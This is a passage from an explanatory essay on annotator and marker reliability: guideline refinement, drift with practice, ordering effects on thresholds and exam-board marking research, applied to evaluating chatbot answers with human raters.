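Even then, some revision is necessary. Pastor and Oostdijk narrowed their guideline because annotators without a shared scope may differ only about which topics count, and such differences reveal nothing about how they interpret an argument. They then kept every annotator's original label. Calibration is similar in *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a content moderation benchmark. Its annotators agree on criteria for when a case is "underdetermined", meaning that the evidence does not settle which rule applies, and do not force an answer. This preserves the ambiguity in the data while giving everyone the same instructions for recording it.

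It is harder to tell when revisions have removed the avoidable disagreement. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, ten professional annotators labelled about 50 items per task. The researchers collected their questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines. In the main round, Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.39 for judging whether a text raised a privacy concern about disease to 0.84 for sorting billing scenarios into 31 classes. The researchers attribute the remaining disagreement to genuine difficulty. But one round of questions can't establish this, because annotators may not notice a gap in the guidelines, as with the missing handrail rule in Laux and colleagues' experiment.

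### Human guidelines given to language models

A language model can follow a project's conventions only if someone has written them down, so its errors can expose gaps in the guidelines that trained people fill without thinking. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) tested this in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, using three collections of biomedical abstracts in which human curators had marked diseases, chemicals and other terms. They gave language models either a short instruction or the guideline written for the curators.

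| GPT-5's F1 score against the curators' labels | Short instruction | Original guideline | Refined guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The large improvement on NCBI Disease is unlikely to reflect new medical knowledge, because GPT-5 could presumably already recognize a disease. It presumably could not predict which words the curators would include or how they would classify them.

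To refine the guideline, Kim and colleagues had the model label ten abstracts and compare its answers with the curators'. The model identified the most frequent type of error, proposed a general rule with exceptions, and added it to the guideline. The cycle stopped when a revision no longer helped. In NCBI Disease, GPT-5's most common error at first was overlooking conditions listed among a patient's features, such as microcephaly and short stature. The original guideline had no explicit rule for such lists. Under the new rule, annotators were to mark each condition in the list separately, leave out general words such as "symptoms", and handle phrases such as "breast and ovarian cancer" under an existing rule.

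After this change, the model missed one condition in the ten abstracts instead of seven, but it also began to mark some phrases that the curators had not. Across all the models and collections, refinement added only 0.01 to 0.03 to F1 on 100 new abstracts. Ten abstracts can reveal only a few of a guideline's gaps, and a rule written for one type of error can cause errors of another type.

He and colleagues searched for gaps on a larger scale, without an answer key. Two experts had drafted a codebook, their name for a guideline, for classifying what tutors say to students, and had then revised it in weekly meetings over six months. The researchers went back to the first draft and had six AI models apply it to 6,595 utterances. They measured the models' disagreement on each utterance as

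D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

where p is the share of models choosing a given label, the sum runs over the labels chosen, and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six agree and 1 if each picks a different label. An even split between two labels gives 0.39.

The experts then gave feedback based on the utterances with the most disagreement, and an AI model used this feedback to rewrite the first draft. In one version, the experts labelled these utterances and explained their reasons. In another, they answered general questions about the rules without seeing the utterances. The researchers scored each codebook by how often AI models using it matched the experts' agreed labels on other utterances.

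| Codebook | Accuracy of the AI models' labels |
|---|---|
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |
| First draft revised using answers to general questions (best setting) | 60.5% |
| First draft revised using labelled cases with reasons | 64.9% |

The experts' codebook probably left out some of what they had settled in their meetings. The experts could rely on those conversations when they labelled, but the models had only the codebook. A codebook written by another model may also have been easier for the models to follow. The result doesn't show that a project can skip the six months of meetings, because the feedback came from experts who already knew the task.

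Labelling real cases worked better than answering abstract questions about rules, which fits Shankar and colleagues' argument that people work out their criteria by judging examples. The experts' decisions were also essential, because when He and colleagues tried two automatic methods that revised the codebook without correct labels, both produced worse results than the unrevised draft. Disagreement among the models could show where a rule was missing, but only the experts could decide what the rule should be. If all six models misread a rule in the same way, D would be 0 and the experts would never see the problem.

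## Labelling the same texts before and after weeks of practice

When annotators relabel texts after a guideline has been rewritten, it is hard to separate the effect of practice from that of the new wording. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* comes closer to isolating the effect of practice. Its 25 annotators labelled 30 texts each, spent two weeks on about 174 others, and then labelled the first 30 again from scratch.

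The texts were AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Annotators marked which of 20 techniques the person used, such as flattery, and described the person's intentions, the teenager's reactions and the possible consequences. Ten annotators counted as experts (five psychologists and five communication specialists). The other 15 were teachers, parents and adolescents, five of each. Each dialogue was labelled by five annotators, one from each group.

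After the first 30 texts, the researchers held a calibration session to answer questions and clear up technical misunderstandings, so practice was not quite the only difference between the rounds. They discussed no actual texts, to avoid influencing particular judgements, but an answer about a definition could still have changed later labels. The study also had no gold answers, so it can show that labels changed but not directly whether they improved.

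### Faster and more certain, but no closer together

| | First round | Repeat round |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among all annotators (alpha) | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| Agreement among experts | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Agreement among non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Average time per text | 6.6 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Average certainty, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.67 | 3.92 |

Alpha here compares the sets of techniques that annotators marked. If one annotator marks flattery and guilt while another marks flattery and threats, they share one of the three techniques marked, so their disagreement is two-thirds. The overall rise of 0.008 was not statistically significant. The experts' rise of 0.022 was also small, and only two experts labelled each text.

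Annotators became significantly faster. Remembering the repeated texts may have helped, but it can't fully explain the gain, because they also sped up steadily during the two weeks of new texts. In questionnaires, they rated their competence and confidence higher after the final round.

Experts also listed more possible consequences per text in the repeat round, an average of 3.27, up from 2.28, while the non-experts' average barely changed (2.45 to 2.51). The experts may have learned to notice more, or they may have learned what kind of answer was expected. The significance tests treat the texts as separate observations, but only ten experts wrote the answers, so a few enthusiastic people could account for much of the increase.

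Confidence can grow without agreement because practice makes a private rule feel familiar, whether or not anyone else uses it. Suppose two doctors at the chatbot company are unsure whether to flag a missing eye examination, so each guesses, and they agree about half the time. After 200 answers, one always flags the omission and the other never does. Both now work faster, feel surer and repeat their own labels perfectly, but they disagree on every such answer. Neither will find out unless somebody compares their labels or shows them a gold item. Annotators in Bassi and colleagues' project on persuasion techniques got that information from weekly feedback, whereas the annotators here worked mostly from written definitions and examples.

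Annotators found the work more demanding after practice. Their average total on NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, rose from 50.8 to 60.6. Their scores for their own performance fell, and the researchers suggest that they had become more aware of their mistakes. In the standard version of the questionnaire, however, a lower performance score means that people think they did better. If the study used that version, the fall would be consistent with the rise in confidence.

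### Three reasons for a changed label

Annotators' agreement with their own first-round labels averaged an alpha of 0.442, and was higher for experts (0.514) than for non-experts (0.394). Annotators differed from their own earlier labels about four-fifths as much as from other people's (1 − alpha is 0.558 against 0.677). The repeated texts weren't hidden among new ones, so memory may have made the annotators look more consistent than they were.

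Low self-agreement is a bad sign if it comes from careless errors, but annotators can also change labels because they have learned something, or because their threshold for flagging has moved without affecting their accuracy. To see how a project could tell these causes apart, suppose a doctor labels 100 chatbot answers in January and again in March, and about 20 labels change. The people who wrote the guideline have set the correct label for all 100 answers, 30 of which should be flagged.

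| | Random errors | Moved threshold | Learned the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed from "flag" to "no flag" | about 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Changed from "no flag" to "flag" | about 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Correct in January | 89% | 90% | 80% |
| Correct in March | 89% | 90% | 100% |
| Same label on hidden repeats within March | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The first doctor made random errors on 11% of answers in each round, like doctors C and D. The second flagged the 20 most dangerous answers in January, which was 10 too few, and the 40 most dangerous in March, which was 10 too many. In January, the third flagged routine omissions and missed harmful delays, but had corrected both mistakes by March. All three kept about 80% of their January labels, so self-agreement between the rounds can't distinguish them.

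*How Annotation Trains Annotators* has evidence only about the direction of the changes. Annotators used almost the same number of technique labels in both rounds (1,821 and 1,816), but on average they kept only 65% of their labels for a given technique. They kept about 75% for flattery and 41% for "liking", a vaguer category. In the repeat round they used "liking" 25% less often and "labeling", a more specific technique, 46% more often. The most common change was from "liking" to "labeling".

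The researchers interpret this as progress from broad, intuitive categories to precise ones. Random errors would not favour one direction, so annotators probably did change how they applied some definitions. But the three most common substitutions account for only 36 of the roughly 600 first-round labels that annotators dropped. Without gold answers, there is also no way to tell whether annotators improved or just got used to calling the same behaviour by another name.

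If each annotator had also labelled some texts twice within the first week and some twice within the last, the researchers could have measured short-term inconsistency at both stages. Any change between the rounds beyond that inconsistency would then have to come from something more lasting, such as learning or a shift in the annotator's threshold.

### Models trained on early and late labels

The researchers looked for improvement indirectly, by training AI models on the labels from each round. For each repeated text, they trained the models on the techniques that at least three of the five annotators had marked. They then tested the models on labels from the two weeks between the rounds. The score, from 0 to 1, is the average overlap between the techniques the model marked and those the annotators marked.

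| Model and training | First-round labels | Repeat-round labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 3 examples in the prompt | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 10 examples | 0.487 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 30 examples | 0.521 | 0.536 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, further training on the labelled texts | 0.268 | 0.275 |

The later labels gave a higher score every time, but the gains were small. DeepSeek scored 0.383 with no examples. Adding 30 examples from the first round raised its score by 0.138, and using the later labels instead added another 0.015. When the researchers counted a technique as present if only two annotators had marked it, the gain from the later labels was no longer significant.

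This test can also favour the later labels for a reason unrelated to their quality. The annotators labelled the first 30 texts before the calibration session, and the repeats and test texts after it. If the session changed how they used a category, the later labels would match the test labels better, whether or not the new usage was more accurate. Specialists from outside the project would have to label the test texts to settle this.

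### How often other annotators repeat their labels

A longer gap between labels gives annotators more time to forget their answers. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (Bible, Qi and Toyoura, 2026) uses webcam images of Mount Fuji, labelled by how visible the mountain is: perfect, clear, cloudy or obscured. One of the researchers labelled a reference set in May 2025, then relabelled 232 images in August and changed 54% of the exact labels.

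That figure probably overstates how much the annotator's judgment of the mountain's visibility had changed. Only 161 of the 232 images received a visibility class both times. The May reference labels had no class for unusable images, such as those too dark to read, so the annotator probably marked the other 71 as unusable in August. If so, more than half of the changes came from the extra class, and the annotator changed only about a third of the labels on the remaining 161.

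Of those 161 images, 94% stayed within one class of their earlier label, and 89% stayed in the same broad category, either good visibility (perfect or clear) or poor (cloudy or obscured). Students who labelled images from the reference set matched its broad category 90.2% of the time, about as often as the person who made the set matched their own earlier labels.

The students matched the exact class only 49.1% of the time, partly because they placed the boundary between "cloudy" and "obscured" differently from the reference labels. When the reference label was "cloudy", 59% of their votes were "obscured" and only 21% were "cloudy". Bible and colleagues found this confusion in every student for whom there were enough reference images to tell. The written rules contrasted "substantial cloud overlap" with a mountain "mostly or completely hidden", which leaves the boundary between the two unclear.

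Hidden repeats measure annotators' consistency over a much shorter period. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two experienced language technology researchers judge 1,000 uses of "rather than" in research papers. Each marked a use as annoying if it annoyed them, legitimate if it didn't, or "unsure". Each of two batches repeated 40 early items later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats and the other to 67.

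Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the second changed two to "annoying" and none away. Neither annotator shows a clear shift in threshold within a batch, though there were too few changes to rule out a modest shift.

The two annotators differed much more from each other about what annoyed them. Of the 138 uses that annoyed at least one of them, only 19 annoyed both. The task asked for personal reactions, and each annotator's reactions were fairly stable, so their disagreement is mostly a difference in taste.

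### Speed and agreement, batch by batch

Faster labelling, which project managers often worry is a sign of carelessness, does not seem to explain why kappa fell from 0.92 to 0.60 in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, the study of Setswana tweets. Timestamps for every label show that the typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But the annotators sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was steady. Agreement fell most sharply, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches, after speed had levelled off. The three annotators also took about the same time over tweets they agreed on as over tweets they disagreed on.

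Annotators may get faster early in a project because they stop looking up definitions and learn the software, so speeding up is weak evidence of carelessness. The researchers looked for "autopilot" labelling, which means giving the same label many times in a row. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. But given the dataset's mix of positive, negative and neutral tweets, careful labelling of tweets in random order would produce runs of about 1.6. An annotator who used "neutral" more often in the late batches would also produce longer runs, even while reading every tweet.

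The strongest pattern concerned when the annotators worked.

| Time between the first and last annotator's label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 minute to 1 hour | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The researchers suggest that people who label a tweet at nearly the same time have similar energy levels and similar views of borderline cases, and they recommend short, shared time windows for each batch. But there are other explanations. Three annotators who spend 10 to 20 seconds per tweet must move through the list almost in step to stay within a minute of one another, which is much easier in the same room. They couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but they could have talked. Close timing was also more common in the early batches, when agreement was high anyway. In the last batch, which ran into the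 end of the semester, the average gap was over 20 days.

If the annotators did confer, a shared time window would raise kappa without making the labels more accurate. A project could test this by having annotators work in the same short window but in separate rooms, then measuring both their agreement and their accuracy on gold items.

### How earlier items shift the threshold

An annotator's threshold can also move within a single session, depending on what they have just seen. Search engine researchers have studied this because they rely on people, called assessors, to judge how relevant a document is to a query. In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration* (Scholer, Kelly and colleagues, 2013), 82 participants began with a set of documents of high, medium or low relevance, and then all judged the same mixed set. According to the summary in *AI Can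 Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), assessors who have seen poor documents tend to score later ones higher. The early documents seem to set a standard of comparison. The 2024 paper looks for the same effect in language models that judge documents in batches.

*Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification* (Roegiest and Cormack, 2016) measured how much the other documents in a set affect assessors' relevance judgments. Assessors judged the same documents relevant 54% of the time when the rest of the set was chosen at random or consisted of documents a computer program was unsure about, but only 42% of the time when the rest had been picked as likely to be relevant.

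A shift of that size could distort a comparison between chatbots. Suppose chatbot X gives many dangerous answers and chatbot Y gives few, but both give the same 50 borderline answers. A doctor reviews all of X's answers and, a week later, all of Y's. The borderline answers look mild among X's dangerous ones, so the doctor flags 21 of them (42%). The same answers look worse among Y's harmless ones, so the doctor flags 27 (54%), even though Y is the safer chatbot.

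Mixing the two chatbots' answers in random order removes this advantage, because both sets of borderline answers then appear among the same mix of answers. This works best when each doctor gets a different order. If every doctor sees the same sequence, an answer that follows ten harmless ones will look worse to all of them, and they may agree on a label that depends on its position.

Even when answers are shown in random order, the doctors' threshold can depend on the overall mix. If next year's chatbots give fewer dangerous answers, doctors may begin to flag milder ones, and the published failure rate will fall by less than the true rate. Zamaraeva and colleagues favoured papers from 2026 in their second batch but kept some from 2019, citing earlier research showing that the share of a category in a sample can change how readily people apply it. Bible and colleagues showed images from a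 fixed reference set about one time in ten in every session. The chatbot company could similarly include the same 50 gold answers in every year's evaluation. If doctors flag more of those 50 than they did the year before, their threshold has moved.

Scholer and colleagues recommend showing assessors documents at several levels of relevance early on, so that they set their thresholds against the full range. The chatbot company would therefore train its doctors on a mix of clearly dangerous, borderline and harmless answers. Most of the evidence comes from people judging topics they had no expertise in, and a specialist with firm views may be harder to influence. But the specialists at Google Health arrived with thresholds shaped by the patients in their clinics, which may be a slower version of the same effect.

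Hidden repeats can reveal whether the doctor's threshold is moving. The company could show the doctor the same borderline answers once after a run of harmless answers and again after a run of dangerous ones. If the doctor flags them mainly after the harmless ones, the preceding answers are affecting the labels. If the labels change equally often in both directions, random error is more likely.

To detect drift over weeks, annotators have to label the same texts twice, weeks apart. Zamaraeva and colleagues repeated items only within a batch. Their second annotator found 5.6% of the 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The rise could be due to chance, a different mix of sentences or a lower tolerance for the phrase. Repeating items across batches would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

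## Exam markers and classroom observers

Examination boards also have to keep many people to one standard for weeks at a time. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) traces research on how well they manage this back to 1912. Much of the recent evidence comes from England, where pupils take GCSE exams at 16 and used to take a national English test at 14. Markers score each answer against a mark scheme, which serves as their guideline, and a senior examiner's mark normally counts as correct. Boards in England commonly have one person mark each essay, according to *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026), so a strict marker can lower a pupil's grade.

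Exam boards have traditionally hired teachers as markers. When teachers became hard to recruit, researchers began to test whether other people could mark as well as teachers.

### Graduates, teachers and experienced markers

In *Is Teaching Experience Necessary for Reliable Marking?* (Royal-Dawson and Baird, 2006), 57 people from four groups marked the same 98 English tests taken by 14-year-olds. The English graduates had never taught, the trainee teachers had a little classroom practice, and the teachers had at least three years' experience but had never marked for an exam board. The experienced markers had taught and had marked this test before. Everyone attended two days of training and received the chief marker's marks and comments on ten sample papers.

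The table compares each group's marks with the chief marker's. A correlation of 1 means two people's marks rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Group | Number of markers | Correlation, whole test | Correlation, Shakespeare reading task | Correlation, Shakespeare writing task | Average gap from the chief marker, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English graduates | 17 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 7.0 |
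| Trainee teachers | 16 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 6.5 |
| Teachers | 15 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 6.1 |
| Experienced markers | 9 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 6.9 |

The graduates' correlations were significantly lower than the experienced markers' on the whole test and on both Shakespeare tasks. The trainees' were lower on the whole test and the Shakespeare reading task. On the 13 short reading questions and the general writing task, the groups' correlations did not differ significantly.

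Markers' backgrounds also made no significant difference to how far their marks were from the chief marker's, or to how often they gave pupils the same final level. Graduates agreed with the chief marker's level for 58.7% of pupils and experienced markers for 58.9%. Many pupils can therefore still receive a different level when the correlation is about 0.9. Royal-Dawson and Baird cite an analysis of earlier exams in which 40% to 50% of candidates did not receive the same grade despite a correlation of 0.90.

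The researchers suggest that teachers did better on the Shakespeare tasks because they knew the curriculum and what to expect from pupils of that age. The chief marker was a veteran examiner, so teachers may also have matched him because they shared his expectations. With only nine experienced markers, the study could have missed small differences on the other tasks. But on the short reading questions, the graduates were slightly closer to the chief marker, with an average gap of 2.3 marks out of 32, compared with 2.6 for the experienced markers.

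Meadows and Billington (2010) ran a larger study of GCSE English marking, *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*. They had 97 examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates from other subjects mark 199 part-scripts (sections of pupils' papers). Overall, the four groups were equally accurate. The examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates but no more consistent than the trainees, and some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners. Some questions were harder for particular groups to mark, but surface features such as the number of marks available did not predict which questions these were.

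Officials and exam boards have drawn different lessons from this research. QCA's *Research into marking quality* (2009), from the government's exam regulator, concludes from the study that there is no justifiable reason to consider background when recruiting markers. AQA's *Inside assessment* (2019), a journal from one of England's largest exam boards, stresses that trained teachers with examining experience were more accurate on some GCSE English questions. Both readings can be right, because an average over all questions can hide a difference on a few. The average matters if a board gives each marker whole papers, but a board that distributes questions separately can send the difficult ones to teachers.

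AQA describes the skills needed to mark short answers as generic. Markers have to interpret the mark scheme as intended and follow instructions, which AQA expects most graduates to be able to do whatever they studied. Longer answers are harder to mark. In an AQA study of 43 people marking psychology questions, 98% of the marks for a short answer were within the permitted distance of the principal examiner's mark, compared with 72% for a 12-mark discussion question.

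Matching essays to specialists may not make marking more accurate. In an English literature exam, AQA found that examiners who taught the text a pupil had written about were no more accurate than examiners who didn't. However, examiners who taught more texts were more accurate. For each additional text an examiner taught, the average gap from the senior examiner's mark fell by 0.27 marks on a 40-mark essay. AQA suggests that examiners who teach many texts learn to recognise general skills of analysis, while those who teach few may look for their favourite interpretations. This explanation is uncertain, because examiners who teach more texts may also differ in other ways.

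### What meetings and sample answers achieved

Exam boards normally calibrate markers by holding meetings about the mark scheme and by giving them sample answers with the correct marks. Baird, Greatorex and Bell (2004), in *What makes marking reliable?*, tested both methods and found that neither improved reliability. The same researchers give more detail in a conference paper, *'Tools for the trade'* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002).

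In the first experiment, one group of English examiners received sample answers from the middle of each band of marks, another received answers that only just reached the band, and a third received none. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their marks were from the principal examiner's, but the examiners with mid-band samples marked more strictly than the others. They may have treated a typical answer for a band as the minimum needed to enter it. Doctors could make the same mistake if all the "flag" examples in the chatbot company's guideline were extremely dangerous, and might then pass answers that were only moderately dangerous.

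In the second experiment, all the History examiners received the mark scheme and sample answers. One group attended a meeting at which the principal examiner decided how to interpret the scheme, another settled the interpretation through discussion, and a third had no meeting. Reliability did not differ significantly between the groups.

The examiners still valued the meetings. The 35 of 45 who returned a survey rated them 6.25 out of 7 for usefulness in standardising marking, the same as the mark scheme. They said the meetings boosted their confidence and made them feel part of a team. But greater confidence did not bring closer agreement, as was also the case with the annotators who practised on AI-written dialogues.

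These null results come from experienced examiners, many of whom probably understood the mark scheme without help. New annotators with an unfamiliar guideline may need more help. *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?* cites a study of mathematics and physics marking that included graduates with no teaching or examining experience. In that study, a meeting had a much greater effect on questions that required complex judgement. The paper itself concludes that boards could reasonably look for cheaper methods than face-to-face meetings, and that the need for standardisation may decrease with experience.

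### Severity, central tendency and adjusted marks

Exam researchers call a marker's general strictness severity, which resembles a high threshold for awarding marks. A marker who shows central tendency is reluctant to use the ends of the scale, and so gives weak essays too many marks and strong essays too few. Suppose three markers score the same five essays out of 20.

| | Marks for the five essays | Average mark | Correlation with the correct marks | Average gap from the correct marks |
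|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct marks | 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 10 | | |
| Severe marker | 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 8 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Marker with central tendency | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| Erratic marker | 9, 6, 13, 10, 12 | 10 | 0.58 | 2.4 |

A board can correct the severe marker's scores by adding 2 to each. It can correct central tendency by doubling each mark's distance from 10, which turns 8 back into 6 and 12 back into 14. No such formula can correct the erratic marker's scores, so someone has to mark those essays again.

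The severe marker and the marker with central tendency both have a perfect correlation with the correct marks, although most of their marks are wrong. In Royal-Dawson and Baird's results, the experienced markers ranked the papers more like the chief marker than the graduates did, but their marks were on average almost as far from his as the graduates' were. Differences in severity might also explain this.

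An exam board has to estimate a marker's severity from a sample of essays. Suppose a marker's scores on nine check essays average 2 marks too low, with a standard deviation of 3 marks. The standard error of the average is 3 / √9 = 1, so the marker's true severity could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 4 marks. If the board always added the full estimate to a marker's scores, it would tend to overcorrect the markers who looked most severe, because extreme estimates are partly due to chance.

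Longford (1993), in *Reliability of Essay Rating and Score Adjustment*, deals with this by separating the variation in severity between raters from the inconsistency of each rater. His method then looks for the estimates of candidates' true scores that have the smallest average squared error. A simplified version for one marker, assuming that markers are neither too strict nor too lenient on average, is

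adjustment = estimated severity × τ² / (τ² + σ² / n)

Here τ² is the variance of true severity among markers, σ² is the variance of the marker's individual gaps, and n is the number of check essays. If markers' true severities have a standard deviation of 1, the board should add 2 × 1 / (1 + 9/9) = 1 mark. With 90 check essays, it could add 2 × 1 / (1 + 9/90), or about 1.8 marks.

### How severity changes during and between seasons

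A correction calculated in the first week works only while the marker's severity stays the same. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), a University of Bristol report, analysed quality checks from the 2008 English writing test for 14-year-olds. At the first check, most groups' average marks were close to an expert panel's, but on the shorter writing task experienced markers averaged 0.4 marks below the panel and new markers 0.9 below. By the fifth check, the experienced markers were a quarter of a mark more lenient and the new markers half a mark more lenient, which brought both groups closer to the panel. Most other changes over time were not statistically significant.

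The markers knew which papers were checks and that they could lose the work if they marked those badly. They may have been more careful with those papers than with the rest, so the results don't show how much severity changed in ordinary marking.

Small average changes can also hide larger individual ones, since some markers may become stricter while others become more lenient. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found that new markers, experienced markers and team leaders were similarly accurate overall and changed in similar ways over time, but individual markers' accuracy varied significantly from one time to another.

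Markers can come to agree more without becoming more accurate. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed the raters of an exam essay over five periods. During that time, supervisors received feedback on the raters' severity and passed it on to them. The raters' severity drifted towards the average. This makes marks fairer between pupils, but the average may be too strict or too lenient.

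An exam board also cannot rely on last year's estimates of its raters. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers a large group of raters who marked the writing paper of a national English exam between 2002 and 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, which made them difficult to predict from one exam to the next.

### Classroom observers and "super-human" models

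Errors in human ratings also affect models trained on them. Developers train automated essay scorers on such ratings, but according to *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality* (2018), researchers rarely examine the quality of those ratings.

Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, studied this problem using ratings of classroom teaching from human experts, GPT models and encoders, which are language models that convert text into numbers, used here to produce a score. The experts' ratings had very low reliability. By standard metrics, the encoders achieved state-of-the-art and even "super-human" results on all the rating tasks. After accounting for the unreliability of the labels, Hardy found spurious correlations and racial biases across the models and the humans.

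A made-up example shows how a model can appear to beat human observers without measuring the quality of teaching at all.

1. Suppose real teaching quality accounts for 16% of the variance in observers' ratings. Another 9% comes from how quiet the class is, which the rubric says to ignore and which is unrelated to quality. The other 75% is random error that differs from one observer to the next.
2. Two observers rate the same lessons. Their ratings have only quality and quietness in common, which together make up 25% of the variance, so the ratings correlate at 0.25. The developers take this as the human level of performance.
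3. The developers train a model on thousands of ratings. It cannot learn the random errors, because they follow no pattern, but it can learn that quiet classes get higher ratings. Suppose it learns to score quietness and nothing else.
4. They compare the model's scores with one observer's ratings. The correlation is √0.09 = 0.30.
5. Since 0.30 is higher than 0.25, they report that the model outperforms people.

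| | Correlation with an observer's ratings | Correlation with real teaching quality |
|---|---|---|
| A second observer | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| A model that scores only quietness | 0.30 | 0 |
| A model that scores quality perfectly | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The model has an advantage because it adds no random errors of its own, whereas random errors in the second observer's ratings lower that observer's correlation with the first. The useless model achieves a higher correlation even though it and the second observer are compared with the same ratings, unlike the grader and the doctors in the HealthBench example.

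Noisy ratings also make good models look poor. A model that measured teaching quality perfectly would reach a correlation of only 0.40 with an observer's ratings, which many developers would consider a poor result. Hardy finds that when labels are poor, standard metrics can hide the quality of both the labels and the models.

Researchers can correct for random error by dividing the model's correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. In this example, that gives 0.30 / √0.25 = 0.60, which is how well the model would match the average rating of a very large panel. This is far from the true figure of 0 because the whole panel favours quiet classes. To find a shared bias, researchers have to compare lessons of similar quality that differ in the suspect feature, such as a quiet class and a noisy one.

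Hardy finds that, on some tasks, encoders could reduce the cost of human rating by 80% and also reduce bias. Adding GPT ratings to human ratings would have made the results worse. Newer models may do better, but comparing them with equally unreliable ratings could still mislead evaluators.

### What AI evaluators can borrow from exam boards

The marker experiments suggest that evaluators should test annotators on the task instead of relying on their credentials. Royal-Dawson and Baird describe an exam in Queensland, Australia, whose markers did not have to show subject knowledge. The exam authority chose them partly by their performance on recruitment tasks. An AI project could have specialists and trained non-specialists label a sample of each type of item, then hire specialists only for the types they label better. The project needs the sample because, as Meadows and Billington found, an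 item's surface features may not reveal which annotators it needs.

Domain knowledge still matters. An English graduate knows far more about English than most 14-year-olds, and a mark scheme lists many of the acceptable answers. But a doctor grading a medical chatbot may see advice that goes beyond what they know, with no list of acceptable answers to consult.

Exam boards can also check their markers much more thoroughly. AQA mixes hidden gold items, known as seeds, into on-screen marking. Markers who fail a set number of seeds have to stop marking. In 2018, markers scored about 12 million seed responses.

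Even that may not be enough to identify every unreliable marker. AQA calculated that, with a permitted difference of one mark, a marker would need 19 seeds on a four-mark question and 57 on a seven-mark question for an 80% assurance of detecting marking error. In a sample of ten markers and six questions, 12 of the 60 marker-question combinations had too few seeds to reach 80%. One marker marked outside the permitted range on 9 of 26 seeds for a two-mark question, and AQA's method still did not find strong evidence of inconsistency. A small set of gold items may miss a moderately unreliable annotator, though it can catch one who is not trying.

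Exam boards can do this checking because their tasks are large and stable. AQA set more than 12,000 questions in 2018 and marked over 10 million scripts, so one carefully marked seed can test many markers. AI benchmarks often contain thousands of different questions, and in HealthBench many of the criteria apply to only one conversation. A senior expert may then spend as long deciding the correct label for a gold item as an annotator spends labelling a real one.

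Supervision is also harder to reproduce. AQA found weak evidence that new examiners marked less accurately in teams where almost two-thirds of the members were new, perhaps because team leaders had too little time for each new examiner. When an AI project introduces a new task, nearly everyone is new to it, sometimes including the people who wrote the guideline.

Exam boards write a new paper each year, but the pupils and the curriculum change slowly. A new AI model can produce kinds of answers that nobody anticipated when writing the guideline. The chatbot company therefore needs both fixed gold answers, to detect a change in its doctors' threshold, and new ones from the latest chatbot, to test whether the doctors can recognise that chatbot's mistakes.
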